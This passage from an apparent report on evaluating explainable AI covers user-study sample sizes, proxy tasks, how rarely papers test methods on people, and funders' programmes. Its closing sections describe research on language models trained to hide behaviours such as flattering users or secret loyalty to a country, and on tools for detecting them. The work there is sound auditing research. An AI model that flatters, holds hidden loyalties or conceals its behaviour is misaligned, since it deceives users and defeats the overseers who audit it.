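Even these numbers may be too low. Explanations in Haag's pooled experiments improved accuracy by an average of only 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting an improvement that small over unexplained advice takes about 1,900 people per group. DARPA's participants would have filled six groups of that size.

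Researchers need fewer participants if each one tries both versions. If participants' two scores correlate at 0.5, about 196 people can give as precise a comparison as 784 who each try only one version. But what people learn from one version can affect how they use the other, so half of them should see the versions in the opposite order.

Expert users are much scarcer than online participants. With two groups of 20 radiologists, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, ten times the pooled average effect. A shared test could screen methods with lay people and use experts only for the two or three that remain, although the screening might eliminate a method that suits experts.

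No single task suits every method, so a funder could set one common task for images and another for planning, and rank methods only within each task. That would also leave fewer pairs of methods to compare.

### Guessing the AI's answer instead of deciding

Teams often save effort by using a proxy task, such as the Rutgers test in which radiologists predicted the network's diagnosis. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether proxy tasks lead to the same conclusions as real decisions.

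Participants in two experiments saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and guessed what a simulated AI would answer. In the other, 102 people answered the question themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. Each explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and everyone who saw explanations used both kinds.

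| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Guessing the AI's answer** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Correct guesses when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results from the guessing task did not indicate that the photographs would help people catch errors. Trust ratings from the real decisions were misleading, because they favoured the ingredient lists. Ratings from the guessing task favoured the photographs, but this was probably luck, since the preference reversed once people had decisions to make.

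Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal comes from mental effort. People who have to guess the AI's answer must study the explanation, and they prefer the one that is easier to use. People making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The differences in trust were small, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the guessing task. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations more closely. So even when people make a real decision, the way researchers observe them can change the result.

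The experiment gives funders a reason to ask for evidence that a given proxy task predicts real decisions before they accept the proxy. It covers one task and two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't prove that proxy tasks always mislead.

Buçinca and colleagues concede that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow the field down. Paying lay participants is a small part of that expense. The researchers paid them $5 for a decision task that took about ten minutes. At that rate, paying the 38,000 people in the largest comparison above would cost $190,000, less than 0.3% of the roughly $73 million in DARPA's budget documents. Building a realistic task and finding people who do the job for a living probably cost far more.

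### How seldom researchers test on people

Many explainable AI researchers do not test their methods on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their methods on people.

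The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for words like "human" or "user" next to words like "test", "trial" or "interview", but not for "user study" or "participants". It would have missed an abstract that described "a user study with 200 participants" and used none of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which included a test with users. That survey is probably a better guide to prominent work, though not to the thousands of papers published elsewhere.

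The quality of the 128 studies is also worrying, and the search terms can't explain that. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Several relied on two or three experts, and many did not say whether participants knew the researchers. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that had grammatical errors.

The 2024 review *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* cites an earlier survey in which 32% of papers had no evaluation, 59% had an informal user study, and only 9% had a thorough evaluation with well-defined measures. A funder that requires only "a user study" may therefore get an informal one.

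### How much rigour is enough

Some of the people who advised DARPA on evaluation think large experiments are often the wrong remedy. In *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argue that tests of a prototype must be efficient as well as convincing, and that some rules of laboratory research shouldn't apply to them. All four members of the DARPA programme's psychology team co-wrote the paper.

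The same six people gave more specific advice a year earlier in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2022). They recommended small studies of one or two hypotheses, with experienced operators doing something close to their real work, and objected to evaluations that use only online workers.

They also describe a senior government official who said the military had lost enthusiasm for experiments because many had cost too much, taken too long and produced data that were already out of date. This is a serious problem for research on AI, because a large trial that takes two years may test explanations of a model nobody uses any more.

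Their model of a good study tested a redesigned workstation for operators on a radar plane. An analysis of the operators' work had found 40 problems with the old interface. Eighteen operators had used the old interface for hundreds of hours and the new one for about five, but their performance with the new one was still notably better than the earlier performance recorded in archives.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the design. This is a high bar, because a study with ten people in each of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Some buyers may want improvements that large before they replace a workstation. One person Hoffman's team interviewed would reject any new tool that did not let users succeed at 85% of the key tasks on first use.

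But the ten-person rule would reject almost every explanation that researchers have tested, including some that help a little and are very easy to display. Researchers also can't use it to tell whether an improvement came from the explanation. The radar operators had a new interface, so the comparison with old records was enough to show that the redesign as a whole had worked. To test an explanation, researchers need a comparison group that uses the same AI without it.

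Small studies with real operators and large ones with lay people therefore answer different questions. The first can expose a display that nobody understands or has time to read. The second can show whether one explanation is slightly better than another, at least for the people tested. A funder could reasonably pay for both, and require a few things of any project that promises better decisions:

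- People make the actual decision, and the AI is sometimes wrong.
- A comparison group gets the AI's advice without the explanation.
- The team reports how often people accept right advice and wrong advice, alongside any trust ratings.
- Some participants do the job in question, even if most do not.
- The team fixes its main measure and sample size before it collects data.

Teams can use different tasks, but later reviewers would find it much easier to combine their results if the teams reported the same outcomes.

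### What later funders ask for

In Europe, CHIST-ERA, a network of national research funders, made explainable machine learning a topic of its 2019 call. ANR's *Comité d'évaluation scientifique* (2020) lists the panel that assessed the proposals. The panel's vice-chair, Brigitte Krenn, led a language and interaction group at an Austrian research institute, and its members included academics and a scientist from Apple.

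Since then, several large funders have turned from explanations for end users towards finding faults in models. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Interpretability overlaps with explainable AI but focuses more on what happens inside a model. DARPA developed the programme that followed, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation.

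DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for university applicants, calls for "operational interpretability". It asks researchers to find out what causes a model's behaviour, so that operators can predict it, audit it and trace failures that develop over many steps. The guide requires "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks" as the measure of success. It also warns that automated explanations may be fluent but unfaithful and so lead to over-trust. This is more cautious than DARPA's 2018 budget request, in which the agency hoped explanations would make people confident enough to use AI.

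The programme's aims include operators' understanding and decisions, so user outcomes count in principle. On the programme's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives two interpretability goals, which are to predict emerging failures and to establish what caused them. But the interpretability challenges don't specify an experiment with users or a group without explanations, and a benchmark could measure how well a tool predicts failures without involving operators. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, projects last 12 months, had a budget cap of $1.5 million in the first cycle, and end with a demonstration to the programme's governing council. That is enough money for a good user study, but a demonstration alone would not show that operators make better decisions.

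Another DARPA programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions through explicit logical steps. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that the explanation is meant to come from logical proofs, which a person or another program can verify. This is close to what Fok and Weld recommend, provided that the facts and rules in the proof are true. CLARA also brings back some shared testing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes benchmarks against existing systems and competitive hackathons, and some payments depend on taking part in such events.

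In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, published its first AI strategy in February 2026. Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world* lists explainable AI among the areas it covers, which also include agentic AI and sustainable AI systems. The £1.6 billion announced is for AI as a whole over four years, with no separate figure for explainable AI. The announcement promises practical benefits for people but sets no test that explanations have to pass.

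Schmidt Sciences, a US philanthropy, is much more specific. Its 2026 call offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect or correct deceptive behaviour in language models, such as giving advice that the model internally represents as false. Applicants' tools should outperform methods that have no access to the model's weights. Without that comparison, a team might credit its tool with revealing something that anyone could have learned by asking the model questions. The call also welcomes negative results in which simpler methods perform better.

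It focuses less on users. Teams may study whether detection tools improve the work people and AI do together, or build a dashboard that shows users how truthful a model is. But projects to improve collaboration through transparent reasoning are out of scope unless they also relate to deception.

| Programme | What teams are meant to show | Place of users |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge (DARPA) | Better prediction, explanation and auditing of model behaviour | Operators' decisions are an aim, but no user experiment is specified |
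| CLARA (Daigle) | AI with conclusions that logical proofs can verify | People benefit through verifiable reasons |
| UKRI strategy (Innovate UK) | Practical benefits from AI research in general | No specific test for explanations |
| Interpretability call (Schmidt Sciences) | Detection or correction of deception that beats outside methods | Optional, as an application |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that US federal agencies favour interpretable AI in procurement. For systems that advise officials, agencies should base this preference on tests with those officials, because a readable model can make its users worse at correcting its mistakes, as the experiments with New York flats found.

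### Judging explanations by the faults they find

The shift towards finding model faults is partly justified, because an explanation can be useless to a loan officer but valuable to the engineer who built the system. The visible weights in the flat experiments hindered participants but helped the researchers find the model's weak spot. A funder that judged all explanations by end users' trust or decisions would reject such tools.

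Debugging and auditing also have clearer measures of success, because researchers can plant a fault and see who finds it. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a blinded competition on this principle, in which one side has to detect deceptive behaviour that it doesn't know about in advance.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a shared test of this kind. The researchers trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit to it. Another language model, acting as investigator, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers compared 13 set-ups, including one with ordinary chat alone, and ran each 16 times on every model.

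| What the investigator could use | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped with some models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups, but did not match the best outside methods, which work without access to the internals. The requirement to beat outside methods matters because a team that compared its internal tool only with ordinary chat on the easier models could have reported a success.

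The test ran each of 13 set-ups 16 times on each of 56 models, for about 11,600 investigations, nearly as many as there were people in DARPA's programme. Because every set-up was tested on the same models, the researchers could rank the tools, which DARPA could not do with its eleven methods. But the ranking is limited because the 56 models share only 14 behaviours, all planted by researchers, and naturally occurring faults may be harder to find. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a human auditor or a stronger model might learn more from the internal tools.

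Some tools produced accurate clues when tested in isolation but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator used some tools too little, failed to separate useful clues from noise, or didn't turn the clues into the right guess. People have similar trouble with explanations, which they often skip or misread. So even if a tool for auditors scores well on its own, it still needs to be tested with whoever will use it.

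An explanation tool for auditors should be tested by comparing the same auditor's work with and without it. The evidence for Carnegie Mellon's backdoor tool lacked this comparison. If an auditor finds 12 of 20 planted faults with a tool and 8 without it, the tool has helped her, regardless of how much she says she trusts the model. If the developers want to show the same display to loan officers, they need a new experiment, because finding faults in a model over several days is a different task from deciding in two minutes whether to believe its output about one applicant.
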